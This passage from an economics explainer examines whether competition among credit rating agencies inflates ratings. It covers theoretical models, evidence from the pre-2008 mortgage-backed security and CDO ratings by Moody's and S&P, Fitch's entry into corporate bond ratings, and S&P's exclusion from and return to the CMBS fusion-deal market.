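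The agency risks punishment only when it lies. If it concludes from its analysis that the investment is bad, it has a 90 percent chance of being right, and a bad investment has a 30 percent chance of default, so the chance of exposure is 27 percent. The agency inflates the rating if $70.20 is more than 27 percent of the value of its future profits, that is, if those profits are worth less than $260.

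In general, a single agency inflates if

2αP₁ − P₀ > e·q·F.

Here α is the share of naive investors, P₀ and P₁ are the prices with no rating and with one good rating, e is the accuracy of the agency's analysis, q is the default risk of a bad investment, and F is the value of future profits. This is the earlier honesty condition in reverse. The chance of exposure is e·q, and an exposed agency loses all future business. More naive investors make inflation more profitable. Better analysis increases the gain from inflation, because naive investors pay more for a rating they think is accurate, but it also makes a lie more likely to be exposed.

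If two agencies both inflate, each can charge only for what its report adds to the other's. They do so if

2α(P₂ − P₁) > e·q·F,

where P₂ is the price with two good ratings. In the example the left-hand side is only $4.21. Competition has greatly reduced the gain from inflating, although it will probably reduce future profits as well.

Bolton and colleagues also consider a two-period version in which the model itself determines future profits. Competition reduces the current gain from inflating ratings and the future profits in the same proportion, so one agency and two agencies inflate them under the same condition. The harm from competition in this version must therefore come through shopping. In the example, an agency would be honest in the first period only if it gave the second period more than 3.7 times as much weight as the first.

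### Why two honest agencies can be worse than one

Now suppose that the agencies report truthfully. With one agency, everyone pays $97 after a good report, which is what the units are worth on average. After a bad report, the issuer publishes nothing. Sophisticated investors infer that the report was bad and will pay only $73. The issuer could charge naive investors $85, but it makes more by selling to everyone at $73, which is what the investment is worth. On average, nobody overpays in either case.

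Two agencies disagree 18 percent of the time. The issuer then publishes only the good report. Without seeing the bad one, naive investors pay $97 a unit, although the two findings cancel out and a unit is worth only $85. Each naive investor buys two units and loses $24 on average. Sophisticated investors guess that the issuer has hidden a bad report and buy nothing.

The table averages the result over all investors, including the sophisticated ones, who break even.

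| Agencies | Investors' average loss |
|---|---|
| One, honest | $0 |
| Two, honest | $3.46 |
| One, inflating | $19.20 |
| Two, inflating | $23.41 |

Bolton and colleagues prove more generally that, under their assumptions, an honest monopoly is better for investors than two honest agencies. It is also better for the economy as a whole, partly because shopping can lead issuers to set prices that drive sophisticated investors away. But they prove that two honest agencies are better than one that inflates. In the example, replacing an inflating monopoly with two honest agencies would save investors $15.74 on average. The case against competition therefore depends on agencies being equally honest with and without a rival.

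In this model, every investment gets two good ratings if both agencies inflate, whereas honest agencies sometimes leave an investment with one or none. According to the 2009 draft, seeing more reports is therefore a sign that the agencies are more likely to be inflating.

### What the result depends on

Investors are harmed only if some of them are naive, and Bolton and colleagues assume that a minimum share are. The harm depends just as much on issuers being able to hide an unfavorable report. If issuers had to buy and publish both ratings, investors would pay $85 when the agencies disagreed. Investors would benefit from the second opinion, and an agency could not lose its fee by writing an unfavorable report.

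Other parts of the model are less realistic. It assumes that investors can tell for certain after a default whether an agency lied, which Bolton and colleagues call "somewhat extreme". With two agencies, the model also rules out one way of cheating. An agency might charge a high fee and write a good report, hoping that its rival's report is bad, since the issuer would then depend on the good one. Bolton and colleagues say that if this were profitable, there would be less honesty with two agencies, which would strengthen the case for a monopoly.

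Competition can be better in models with different assumptions. In *Certifier Competition and Product Quality* (Bizzotto, 2013), all buyers are rational and issuers gain nothing by hiding a bad rating. An issuer can work to improve its security before the agencies rate it, and has more reason to do so if the ratings are informative. When agencies care little about their reputations, a second agency can help because buyers can compare the two ratings, and a low one makes a high one look suspicious. When agencies care a lot about their reputations, a monopolist does better because it receives the full benefit of a good reputation. Two agencies rating the same security share that benefit, so each has less reason to protect its reputation.

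Wang and Xu (2015), in *Race to the Top*, find that competition increases rating inflation when agencies publish only the ratings that issuers request, but reduces it when agencies can also publish unsolicited ratings. This suggests that a new competitor could affect ratings of corporate bonds differently from those of structured securities, where arrangers could prevent unsolicited ratings.

Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, doubt that payment by issuers is the main problem. In their model, reputation is enough to keep ratings sound, although some distortion remains because issuers need not reveal every rating they buy. They worry more about regulators' reliance on ratings and about rules that tie a bank's required capital to the riskiness of its assets. If Partnoy is right about the "regulatory license", such rules weaken agencies' incentive to protect their reputations, however many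 agencies there are.

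## Ratings of mortgage-backed securities before 2008

Mortgage-backed securities before 2008 met nearly every condition under which the models predict inflated ratings. Business was booming, the products were complex, and a few arrangers brought most of the deals and could hide ratings they disliked. The ratings proved badly wrong. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Warren Buffett Testifies at FCIC Hearing* (2010), Phil Angelides, who chaired the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission set up by Congress, said that Moody's had rated $869 billion of mortgage securities AAA in 2006 and that 83 percent of that amount was later downgraded. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put under review more than 6,300 mortgage bonds and 1,900 CDOs, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

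Bad ratings alone do not show that competition was to blame, because a monopolist with a poor model could have made the same mistakes. Judging the role of competition requires knowing how the agencies arrived at their ratings and whether one agency's leniency changed what the other did.

### How a deal got its ratings

Banks pooled home loans into residential mortgage-backed securities (RMBS) and sold them in tranches. They then pooled middle-ranking tranches, typically rated around BBB, from many of these deals into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A typical CDO raised at least three quarters of its money by selling tranches rated AAA.

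Witt (2010), who was a managing director in Moody's CDO group in 2004 and 2005, described the rating process to the commission in *Statement of Gary Witt*. A month or two before a planned sale, a bank would call the director in charge of that type of CDO and outline the deal. The director assigned a quantitative analyst and a lawyer, who worked through the details with the bank's analysts in calls, visits and emails. A committee then decided the ratings, based largely on the results of a model, and Moody's confirmed them in a letter just before the deal closed.

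The bank could estimate the ratings well before the rating letter arrived, because Moody's published its CDO method on its website. The offering documents typically made the sale conditional on each tranche getting a particular rating from a particular agency, so the ratings had to be settled in advance.

The bank could deal with S&P at the same time. Griffin and colleagues report that the two agencies did not discuss their assumptions with each other, but that a banker could selectively tell one about the other's preliminary results. The main point of comparison was the size of the AAA tranche each agency would allow.

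Witt gave a simplified example of how that size depended on the assumed correlation between defaults. A pool holds 100 BBB bonds of $1 million each. Each bond has a 5 percent chance of defaulting, and a bond that defaults pays nothing. A senior tranche of $70 million is safe unless the pool loses more than $30 million. Moody's older model replaced the 100 correlated bonds with a smaller number of independent ones. In a large pool with a default correlation of ρ, losses vary as much as they would with 1/ρ independent bonds, so a higher correlation means fewer bonds in the model.

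The table extends Witt's example to a correlation of 0.14, which Moody's assumed in 2004 and 2005 for two bonds backed by subprime or similar home loans.

| Default correlation | Independent bonds in the model | Chance that the senior tranche fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 7 | 0.38% |
| 0.10 | 10 | 0.10% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.003% |

Witt put the ten-bond version at about AA and the twenty-bond version clearly at AAA. Moody's had very little data to choose between such figures. Witt understood Moody's original correlations, from 2000, to be educated guesses based on conversations with analysts who covered each type of loan.

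### Where the threat to leave came in

A bank that disliked an agency's rating could argue, restructure the deal or hire another agency. Witt testified that underwriters could change agencies at any time and readily threatened to do so to pressure an agency on any issue that concerned them.

Some of these demands were about staff. In late 2004 or early 2005, Goldman Sachs asked Witt to keep a Moody's lawyer, Rick Michalek, off its CDOs for a year. Michalek read deal documents with unusual care, which raised the banks' legal bills. Goldman told Witt that it would call a superior if he refused. Witt, who feared that Michalek would lose his job, complied.

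Refusing a deal outright had become rare by 2007. In *Statement and Testimony by Eric Kolchinsky*, Kolchinsky (2010) told the commission that he declined to rate a deal backed by telecoms loans in 2000 and was complimented for it, even though Moody's lost lucrative business. He later ran the Moody's group that rated subprime CDOs, where he managed to refuse only one deal. The banker brought in another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted. Senior managers circulated market share figures, and if the share dropped by a few percentage points, someone had to explain the missing deals.

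Kolchinsky also described how many CDOs had begun to hold exposure to the same index of 20 subprime deals, which made them more likely to fail together. By October 2006, Moody's had a method ready that would have limited this exposure. According to Kolchinsky, the company did not publish it because of concerns about market share.

S&P faced the same pressure. Exhibits from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations include an internal S&P email of May 2004 that begins, "We just lost a huge Mizuho RMBS deal to Moody's". The writer linked the loss to S&P's rating criteria and considered it more serious than losing "one or even several deals" over criteria.

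The SEC (2008) examined Fitch, Moody's and S&P for ten months. None of the three had comprehensive written procedures for rating RMBS and CDOs, and they did not always record why they had departed from their models. Arrangers had, in the examiners' view, "substantial influence over the choice of rating agencies" (SEC Actions, *SEC Staff Report On Credit Rating Agencies*). In one email, an analyst asked whether a decision would cost the agency any business, and how much (The D&O Diary, *SEC Finds Credit Rating Conflicts and Shortcomings*, 2008). However, the examiners reported no evidence that the agencies had chosen their methods or models to win or keep market share.

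Witt's testimony is also less damning than Kolchinsky's. Witt was told to get the ratings right first and maximise profits second, and Moody's accepted a lower market share if a manager could explain why its ratings were right. By Witt's account, S&P failed to update its interest-rate assumptions as rates rose in 2004 and early 2005, so it rated middle-ranking RMBS tranches higher than Moody's did. Moody's lost business until S&P corrected the assumptions in mid-2005.

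Witt gave another example from the start of the crisis, when Moody's tightened its standards for commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS), which are backed by loans on property such as offices and shops. Its managers expected to lose business. Issuers took their deals to more generous agencies, and Witt recalled that Moody's market share fell from 75 to 25 percent.

The two witnesses described different years. Witt left the CDO group in September 2005, while Kolchinsky ran the subprime business in 2007, when CDO volume was several times larger. Kolchinsky also had a grievance, because he had been moved to a lower position after a dispute over ratings that autumn. He acknowledged that nobody had explicitly ordered lower standards. Their testimony is good evidence that banks pressured the agencies, but it is easier to judge from the deals whether that pressure changed the ratings.

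### When Moody's and S&P rated the same deal

Griffin and colleagues began with 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, whose AAA tranches were worth $1.8 trillion. Tranches making up 85 percent of that amount had ratings from both Moody's and S&P. Where both had rated a tranche and at least one had given it AAA, the two ratings matched for 96 percent of the tranches by value.

Investors thought a second rating made a deal safer. When only one of the two agencies had rated a deal, they demanded a yield about 0.04 percentage points higher on its AAA tranches, presumably because they suspected that the other agency had refused. On an average deal, with $547 million of AAA tranches lasting seven years, that difference was worth about $1.5 million, while a second rating cost about $500,000.

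The investors were wrong. Griffin and colleagues counted notices of an "event of default", which a CDO issues when it breaches conditions in its prospectus, for instance by missing an interest payment. Deals rated by only one of the two agencies had about a third the odds of such a notice as deals on which both agreed, after adjusting for year of issue, type of assets and yield at sale. The gap came from deals issued during the boom. Among deals issued up to 2005, those with both ratings had done about as well as the others or slightly better.

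This comparison has weaknesses. Only 11 percent of AAA tranches had a single rating, and those deals may have been unusual in ways the data do not show. Banks may also have sought two ratings for their more doubtful deals or sold such deals to less sophisticated buyers. Griffin and colleagues therefore looked more closely at 716 CDOs for which they had both agencies' assumptions.

The agencies' estimates of how likely the assets underlying these deals were to default differed by 30 percent on average, and their estimates of default correlation by 57 percent. When Griffin and colleagues put both sets of assumptions through S&P's model, the resulting AAA tranches differed in size by an average of 6 percent of the pool. By comparison, the lowest tranches of a CDO might make up only 2 to 5 percent of the pool. Moody's assumptions were more generous in 63 percent of cases.

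Yet the final ratings were usually identical, because the agencies didn't stick to their models. If an agency's model allows a AAA tranche of 70 percent of the pool and the agency approves one of 80 percent, it has adjusted upward by 10 percentage points. An agency may have good reasons for this, such as a capable manager running the pool, but those reasons should have little to do with how large a AAA tranche a competitor's model allows.

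Each agency adjusted its AAA share upward when its competitor's model allowed more AAA. When Moody's model allowed 10 points more than S&P's, S&P adjusted upward by about 7 points. In the reverse case, Moody's adjusted upward by about 3.5 points. Both estimates account for the riskiness of the assets and other features of the deal.

### Why this looks like catering

Deals with two AAA ratings were not safer than deals with one, and S&P's adjustments were connected with Moody's model. Neither would be expected if issuers were only shopping for the most favorable rating. Issuers still had to be able to shop, because an agency has no reason to match a rival's leniency if its client cannot leave.

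Catering also implies that an agency should adjust when its own model is stricter than its rival's, but has no reason to when its model is more generous. The results on this point are mixed. S&P's approved AAA sizes moved towards Moody's model in both directions, though more strongly upward. Moody's adjustments showed no clear response when its own model was more generous, but the difference between the two directions was statistically clear only when Griffin and colleagues compared just the agencies' assumptions about the assets.

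Banks may have caused S&P's downward adjustments by designing deals around Moody's model. Suppose Moody's model allows 79 percent of a deal to be rated AAA and S&P's allows 85 percent. If the bank sets the AAA share at 80 percent to suit Moody's, S&P appears to have adjusted downward by 5 points, even though it only rated the deal it was given. Consistent with this, approved AAA shares differed from Moody's model by an average of 6.5 points and from S&P's by 8.4.

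Deals with large upward adjustments did worse than others, which is evidence against the innocent explanation that S&P had sound information outside its model that happened to support Moody's view. An adjustment one standard deviation larger roughly doubled the odds of a more severe S&P downgrade by June 2010, and raised the odds of a more severe Moody's downgrade by 30 to 40 percent. After the bonds had been sold, each agency moved back towards its original opinion, and S&P tended to downgrade a deal further than Moody's did if it had originally thought the assets riskier.

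Moody's does not disclose its results, so Griffin and colleagues had to reconstruct them from its published method. They do not entirely rule out other interpretations, but shopping alone cannot explain why adjustments followed a rival's model and then predicted downgrades. Investors did not protect themselves either, since yields at sale were no higher on deals with large adjustments.

### More evidence of leniency towards clients

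Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and found that S&P often approved larger AAA tranches than its main model allowed. These adjustments grew between 2004 and 2007, and Griffin and Tang could not explain them by the quality of the manager or the deal's spare income. The deals with the smallest AAA tranches under the model received the largest adjustments and later suffered worse downgrades.

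Griffin and Tang's *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* compares a rating agency's team for rating new deals with the surveillance team that monitored them afterwards. Both teams used the same model, but only the ratings team had to win business from banks. For 355 CDOs that both teams assessed within 180 days, the surveillance team's correlation estimates were about 15 percent higher on average, and it rated the underlying assets a third of a notch lower. Its correlation estimates also predicted downgrades better. On the surveillance team's figures, a fifth of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that failed the agency's own test for AAA, but the agency left those ratings in place.

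The gap between the teams existed before the mortgage market collapsed in 2007, and changes in the pools do not seem to explain it. The gap is strong evidence that dealing with clients affected the assumptions. It is weaker evidence that competition did, because a monopolist that depended on issuers' fees might show the same gap.

If rating agencies favour clients to win business, they should be more lenient towards those who bring more of it. Griffin and colleagues report that *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) found that large issuers of mortgage-backed securities received more favourable ratings and that their securities later performed worse. Investors seem to have been partly aware of this, since they demanded higher yields from large issuers. The favourable ratings fit Frenkel's argument about repeat clients, although large issuers may also have pooled different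 loans from small ones.

### The evidence for shopping

Unlike Griffin and colleagues, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010) found in *The Credit Rating Crisis* that securities with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if the issuer had failed to get a good second opinion. Securities that only S&P had rated did worse than those that only Moody's or only Fitch had rated.

The two studies covered different securities and periods. Benmelech and Dlugosz examined the tranches held inside 534 CDOs, many of them RMBS, with ratings up to January 2008. Griffin and colleagues followed the tranches that CDOs issued, up to June 2010, when far more downgrades had occurred. The result from Griffin and colleagues also held when they compared only CDOs made of asset-backed securities, the kind Benmelech and Dlugosz had studied.

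Both results could therefore be right, with shopping more important for the mortgage bonds and catering for the CDOs built from them. Witt's account of 2004 and 2005 supports this. If S&P's outdated interest-rate assumptions made it more generous on middle-ranking RMBS tranches, issuers would have had reason to drop Moody's and keep S&P, leaving some weak bonds with S&P's rating alone. But Benmelech and Dlugosz note that more than 80 percent of tranches had two or three ratings, which limits the damage such shopping could have done.

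### Other reasons the ratings were wrong

The agencies underestimated how many home loans could default at the same time. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that RMBS and similar securities made up 70 percent of the assets in CDOs of asset-backed securities, and tranches of other CDOs backed by housing another 19 percent. About three quarters of these CDOs' assets consisted of mortgages made in 2005 and 2006. A nationwide fall in house prices would hit nearly all of them at once. Witt conceded that the agencies should have assumed higher correlations, but said that the historical data available at the time would hardly have justified raising them much.

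Errors of this kind could occur without competition, and they spread from one product to the next. Moody's CDO model started from the ratings of the underlying bonds. In September 2007, Kolchinsky learned that Moody's was about to downgrade subprime bonds from 2006 broadly and severely, while the CDO group was still using the old ratings to assess new deals. Kolchinsky's manager declined to act, and Moody's changed its procedure only after Kolchinsky went to the head of credit policy.

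Some analysts knew at the time that their models were inadequate. In an email from the SEC's examination, reported by CFO magazine, one analyst complained that the firm's model missed half of a deal's risk and that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would still rate it". In *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the Senate subcommittee blamed bad models and too few staff as well as competition. These causes are hard to separate. Kolchinsky said that analysts who had too many deals to rate and were under pressure from banks had begun to do the minimum work required.

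Capital rules also encouraged high ratings. A bank could set aside less money against a higher-rated security, and Kolchinsky pointed out that the rules did not define what AAA had to mean. Griffin and colleagues cite work by Stanton and Wallace, who found that the junior tranches protecting senior CMBS investors shrank up to 2007, and saw this as support for the capital-rules explanation. But the rules do not fully explain why banks created so much AAA debt. Benmelech and Dlugosz observe that money market funds could also hold AA bonds, yet banks issued few of them. They also think people may overstate the influence of the Basel II capital rules, because US banks did not yet have to apply them in mid-2008.

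Loans were getting worse as lenders relaxed their standards, and some of the information about borrowers was false, so an agency could have applied an honest method to bad data. But poor loans across the market cannot explain why deals with larger adjustments performed worse than others of the same year and type. Bad data in particular pools might explain some of that difference, but not why the adjustments followed the rival's model.

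### How much blame competition can bear

No study shows what percentage of rating inflation was caused by competition. Griffin and colleagues compared deals of the same year and type, so their estimates don't capture anything that inflated all ratings equally. They could show that a competitor's leniency made some AAA tranches larger than others, but not how large the tranches would have been with a single agency. Issuers would still have paid that agency, and in Bolton and colleagues' model a monopolist may inflate ratings too.

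The size of the adjustments roughly indicates their importance. Suppose S&P's model allows 73 percent of a pool to be rated AAA, and S&P raises this to 80 percent because Moody's model is more generous. The adjustment makes the AAA tranche fail if the pool loses between 20 and 27 percent of its value. If the pool loses half its value, the tranche would have failed anyway. Competition is therefore a convincing explanation for part of the inflation in CDO ratings, but a poor one for the heaviest losses, where shared mistakes about housing mattered more.

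Competition is more to blame if it also discouraged the agencies from correcting those shared mistakes. Kolchinsky's account of the unpublished method is one example of this, and S&P later admitted to something similar.

### What S&P and Moody's admitted

In February 2015, S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the US Department of Justice, 19 states and the District of Columbia over its ratings of RMBS and CDOs. S&P did not admit to breaking the law, but in a signed statement of facts it acknowledged that its decisions about testing and introducing updates to its CDO model had depended partly on how the updates would affect its business with issuers. In 2008, the SEC's examiners had found no evidence of this.

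In January 2017, Moody's agreed to pay nearly $864 million to settle with the Justice Department, 21 states and the District of Columbia. It acknowledged that it had used a more lenient standard than its published one for some AAA ratings and had not announced the change to the market as a whole. Like S&P, it did not admit to breaking the law. S&P's admission is stronger evidence than Moody's that the wish to keep clients influenced how an agency rated their deals.

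## What happened to ratings when new agencies entered

Corporate bonds are a better test of what a new competitor changes than the mortgage boom, because Moody's, S&P and Fitch were already competing to rate structured securities when the boom began. Moody's and S&P dominated corporate bond ratings until the late 1990s, when Fitch began to grow into a serious competitor. Later, banks stopped hiring S&P to rate one type of commercial mortgage-backed security (CMBS), and S&P had to win the business back. Researchers have studied both episodes and the arrival of new agencies in several other markets.

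### Fitch's growth in corporate bonds

Fitch dates from 1913, but it remained much smaller than Moody's and S&P until new managers recapitalised it in 1989. It merged with IBCA, a specialist in rating financial institutions, in 1997 and bought two more agencies in 2000. Becker and Milbourn used about 1.1 million bond ratings to measure Fitch's growth. In the median industry, the agency issued less than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

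Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others. Between 1995–2000 and 2001–2006, its average market share rose from 17 to 42 percent in real estate and from 8 to 28 percent in construction, but only from 12 to 15 percent in transport by air, water, truck and pipeline. Becker and Milbourn used these differences to test whether competition from Fitch affected how the incumbents, Moody's and S&P, rated companies. If it did, the incumbents' ratings should have changed more in real estate than in transport.

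Becker and Milbourn included fixed effects in most of their tests because a simple comparison of industries would be misleading: utilities, for example, may always have better ratings than retailers. An industry fixed effect removes anything about an industry that stays constant, and a year fixed effect removes anything that affects all industries in the same year, such as a recession. With both, the tests measure whether the incumbents' ratings rose unusually fast in industries where Fitch's share also did. Some tests also include a fixed effect for each company or bond, so that they compare its ratings only with its own at other times.

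### Ratings rose slightly

Becker and Milbourn found that when Fitch's share of an industry was 14 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, companies' ratings were 0.19 notches higher on average, equivalent to a one-notch upgrade for about one company in five. After they added company fixed effects and 18 measures from company accounts, the estimate fell to about one company in nine and was significant only at the 10 percent level. For individual bonds, the main estimate was equivalent to a one-notch upgrade for about one bond in 17.

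The effect was larger for companies with more debt, which have more to gain from a good rating. The same increase in Fitch's share raised the ratings of companies with above-median debt by about 0.2 notches more than those of other companies. This test compares companies in the same industry and year, so an industry-wide improvement in credit quality could explain the result only if it helped more indebted companies more.

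### Ratings became less informative

Higher ratings would do less harm if they still ranked borrowers accurately and every investor could adjust for the inflated ratings. Becker and Milbourn therefore also measured how closely ratings matched bond yields. Investors demand higher yields on riskier bonds, so an informative rating should help explain the yield.

In about 110,000 bond trades by insurance companies, the link between ratings and yields was about a third weaker when Fitch's market share was 31 percent (the 75th percentile) than when it was 13 percent (the 25th percentile). With the influence of other factors on yields removed, ratings explained 14 percent of the remaining variation in the half of trades where Fitch's share was lower and 8 percent in the half where it was higher.

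Timing could explain some of this difference. In the mid-2000s, when Fitch's share was highest, investors everywhere demanded unusually little extra yield for taking on credit risk. Year fixed effects control for changes in average yields, but not for changes in how much extra yield investors demand for each notch of risk.

The third measure was how well S&P's company ratings predicted default three years later. The table shows how many times as likely lower-rated companies were to default as higher-rated ones.

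| Fitch's share of ratings in the industry | Speculative grade compared with investment grade | B+ compared with BBB |
|---|---|---|
| Low (13 percent) | 7.7 times | 2.4 times |
| Median | 4.7 times | 2.1 times |
| High (31 percent) | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |

The study's most striking result, the fall from 7.7 to 2.2, comes from a regression without controls or fixed effects. The coefficients imply that, where Fitch's share was low, about 2.4 percent of speculative-grade companies and 0.3 percent of investment-grade companies were in default three years later. Where its share was high, the figures were about 1.0 and 0.5 percent. Most of the change therefore came from fewer defaults among speculative-grade companies.

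Rating inflation does not explain that fall. If an agency moves the safest speculative-grade companies up to investment grade, they are safer than the companies they leave but riskier than the ones they join, so the default rate should rise in both groups. A more likely explanation is that Fitch's share was low in the late 1990s, shortly before the wave of corporate defaults in 2001 and 2002. The 7.7 and 2.2 figures probably combine the effects of competition and the business cycle.

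In more careful tests, Becker and Milbourn still found that ratings predicted defaults less well where Fitch's share was high. With year and industry fixed effects and the accounting measures included, the ratings' predictive power was almost two-thirds lower. When Becker and Milbourn also allowed that power to vary by year and industry, the estimated effect of Fitch's share was about half as large and significant only at the 10 percent level. In a test using industry averages, predictive power fell by only 14 percent. The size of the effect is very uncertain because the data included fewer than 200 defaults.

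### Was competition the cause?

Because Fitch did not enter industries at random, something else may have both attracted it and affected the incumbents' ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested several possibilities. Fitch's share was unrelated to the number of ratings, the growth of debt or profitability, which suggests that it did not grow fastest where companies were borrowing heavily and the incumbents had too much work. Company accounts also predicted defaults about as well where Fitch's share was high as where it was low, so Fitch does not seem to have done better in industries where defaults were hard to predict.

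They also used an instrument, a variable that predicts Fitch's share but should have no other connection with ratings. For each industry, they drew a straight line from Fitch's actual share in 1995 to a common share of about 35 percent in 2006. Fitch's predicted gain would be 2.8 percentage points a year in an industry where it began with 5 percent, and half a point where it began with 30 percent. Because the prediction uses only the 1995 share and a common endpoint, a later event in one industry cannot affect it.

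The estimated effect on ratings was several times larger with the instrument, but the estimate varied so much between versions of the test that Becker and Milbourn treated it only as support for the direction of the effect. The instrument also depends on the assumption, which is hard to check, that industries where Fitch started small were not heading for higher ratings for some other reason.

Shopping is an unlikely explanation, because Moody's and S&P rated nearly every corporate bond whether or not the issuer wanted them to. Becker and Milbourn instead suggest that competition reduced the incumbents' future rents (V in the honesty condition), which gave them a reason to protect their reputations. They argue that a third competitor would reduce an agency's rents in a market of any given size, even though Moody's revenue grew by 17 percent a year between 1997 and 2007, mostly because of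 structured products.

### The challenge from Bae, Kang and Wang

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the same market and also measured competition by Fitch's market share, but found no relation between that share and ratings once they controlled for unobservable industry effects. A later review, *Do Credit Rating Agencies Inflate Their Ratings?* (Bae, Driss and Roberts, 2017), explains that some characteristics of an industry may affect both Fitch's share and the ratings of its companies, so the two could rise together even if neither causes the other.

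Becker and Milbourn's fixed effects control for industry characteristics that never change, so the objection matters most for those that change over time. For example, if real estate companies were becoming safer while Fitch was hiring property analysts, ratings and Fitch's market share would both rise without any loss of rating quality.

This is a serious problem for the finding that ratings rose overall, but less of one for the finding about indebted companies, which compares companies within the same industry and year. A general improvement in credit quality would also not explain why ratings became worse at predicting yields and defaults. The data therefore support a small decline in the quality of corporate ratings more than no decline, though the evidence is far weaker than the headline default figures suggest. Bae, Driss and Roberts consider the question open.

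Becker and Milbourn also review earlier evidence that reputation kept the incumbents honest. Covitz and Harrison (2003) examined about 2,000 rating changes by Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002. They found that bond investors anticipated downgrades of large issuers less than other downgrades, the opposite of what we would expect if the agencies had delayed downgrades to protect valuable clients. This does not contradict Becker and Milbourn's findings, because, as they point out, Fitch was only beginning to gain market share in those years.

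Evidence from other countries gives some support to the view that competition lowers standards. In a study of companies in many countries, Hung, Wang and their colleagues found that the global agencies' ratings became more inflated after the agencies lost market power, according to HKUST's *Market Power and Credit Ratings Globally and Japan* (2023). In Canada, Bae and colleagues found that the local agency DBRS gave more favourable ratings when it faced more competition from the three large American agencies. The effect was stronger for companies that relied heavily on debt. Investors paid less attention to DBRS's ratings than to the American agencies', particularly when competition was intense.

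### When a second agency was stricter

Competition had a better effect in the market for insurers' ratings, which measure whether an insurance company can pay its claims. A.M. Best was the only agency issuing these ratings until S&P entered. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012), as summarised by Bae, Driss and Roberts, found that S&P required a stronger insurer than A.M. Best did for a similar rating. Within each A.M. Best grade, the insurers that chose to get a second rating from S&P were stronger than average.

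A strict new agency can attract clients if the existing grades are broad. Suppose A.M. Best gives the same grade to insurers with a 1 percent chance of failure and to insurers with a 3 percent chance. Customers who know only the grade treat them all alike. The safer insurers gain from a second rating that the weaker ones could not get, and a lenient agency would not help them because it would give the weaker insurers the same rating.

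Fitch had less to gain from being strict than the incumbents did, because a third rating was most useful to an issuer if it moved a bond into a better category under an index or investment rule. Becker and Milbourn found that Fitch's ratings were on average 0.2 notches higher than the incumbents' ratings of the same bonds.

The number of competitors may also matter. S&P ended a monopoly in insurance ratings, while Fitch joined two incumbents in corporate bond ratings. In the invented example used earlier, honesty paid with two firms but not with one or three. Baghai and Becker (2016), in *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market*, suggest that the number of competitors explains the different results. They also note that insurers' ratings are mainly for people buying life insurance, whereas institutional investors are the main users of corporate bond ratings. Because the two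 markets differ in both the number of competitors and the users of ratings, comparing them cannot show which matters more.

### When investors paid the new competitor

Egan-Jones, a small American agency, charged investors instead of issuers. Xia (2014) found that after Egan-Jones began rating companies that S&P also rated, S&P's ratings of those companies became lower and followed market measures of risk more closely, and markets reacted more strongly when S&P changed them.

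Egan-Jones may have chosen to rate companies that already worried investors, in which case S&P might have lowered their ratings anyway. But that would not easily explain why S&P's ratings also became more informative.

By being strict, S&P risks losing a client to another issuer-paid agency, but not to Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors. Investors can also compare S&P's rating with Egan-Jones's, which makes leniency easier to detect. In the honesty condition, the chance of exposure therefore rises, while the gain from leniency and the value of future business stay about the same.

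Other comparisons suggest that the source of the fee matters. Strobl and Xia (2012) compared S&P's ratings of American companies with those of Egan-Jones between 1999 and 2009. S&P was more generous to companies that were likely to bring it new business or could more easily switch agencies, such as those with a lot of short-term debt or a recently appointed chief executive. These conflicts of interest raised S&P's ratings by about a fifth of a notch on average, according to Bae, Driss and Roberts. Investors did not seem to adjust for the difference.

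Jiang and colleagues (2012) studied an earlier case in which the payer changed but the competing agencies stayed the same. Issuers were already paying Moody's for corporate ratings when S&P began charging them in 1974. S&P's ratings had been lower than Moody's, but rose to a similar level after the change. They rose most for weaker bonds and for larger and more frequent issuers.

### How S&P lost part of the CMBS market

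Baghai and Becker used S&P's temporary exclusion from part of the CMBS market to study an agency with a strong need to win clients. They looked at "fusion" deals, which combine a few large commercial property loans with many smaller ones and make up about a third of the CMBS market.

The debt-service coverage ratio, a property's income divided by its loan payments, is one important measure of the risk in such a deal. At a ratio of 1.5, income could fall by a third and still cover the payments. In December 2010, S&P changed an assumption it used to calculate this ratio. The new method tended to require a smaller cushion of junior tranches to protect senior investors, but S&P's reports to investors still showed ratios calculated with the old method.

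Investors began asking about the method in July 2011. On 27 July, S&P announced a review after finding "potentially conflicting methods of calculation", and the next day it withdrew its ratings from a $1.5 billion Goldman Sachs deal that was almost ready for sale. The withdrawal delayed the deal for weeks and angered issuers and investors. Issuers did not give S&P another fusion deal for more than a year.

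In September 2012, S&P published new rating criteria that gave its analysts more discretion over how much protection a tranche needed. Some investors thought the criteria were lenient. One fund manager told Reuters that the change "just screams to me that they have to buy market share". A few weeks later, JP Morgan hired S&P and three other agencies for a fusion deal. Some investors took the additional hires as an attempt to calm concerns about S&P.

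### What S&P did to return

Baghai and Becker compared S&P's ratings with Moody's and Fitch's ratings of the same tranches in 153 fusion deals from 2008 to 2014. Differences in loan quality therefore could not explain a gap between the agencies' ratings.

Before the withdrawal, S&P agreed with the other two agencies on every fusion tranche they rated in common. Afterwards, S&P's ratings were higher on average. The range in each row of the table comes from two versions of the test.

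| Fusion deals compared | How much higher S&P's ratings became, in notches |
|---|---|
| All tranches | 0.09 to 0.13 |
| Excluding tranches that every agency rated AAA | 0.23 to 0.26 |
| Issuers with a large share of the CMBS market | 0.14 to 0.22 |
| Issuers with a small share | About 0.03, not significant |

The overall average is low partly because agencies seldom disagree about the safest tranches. The difference between large and small issuers is consistent with S&P wanting to win business. S&P's ratings were also significantly more generous on large deals. The estimates for small deals were not significant, but they were too imprecise to rule out a similar effect.

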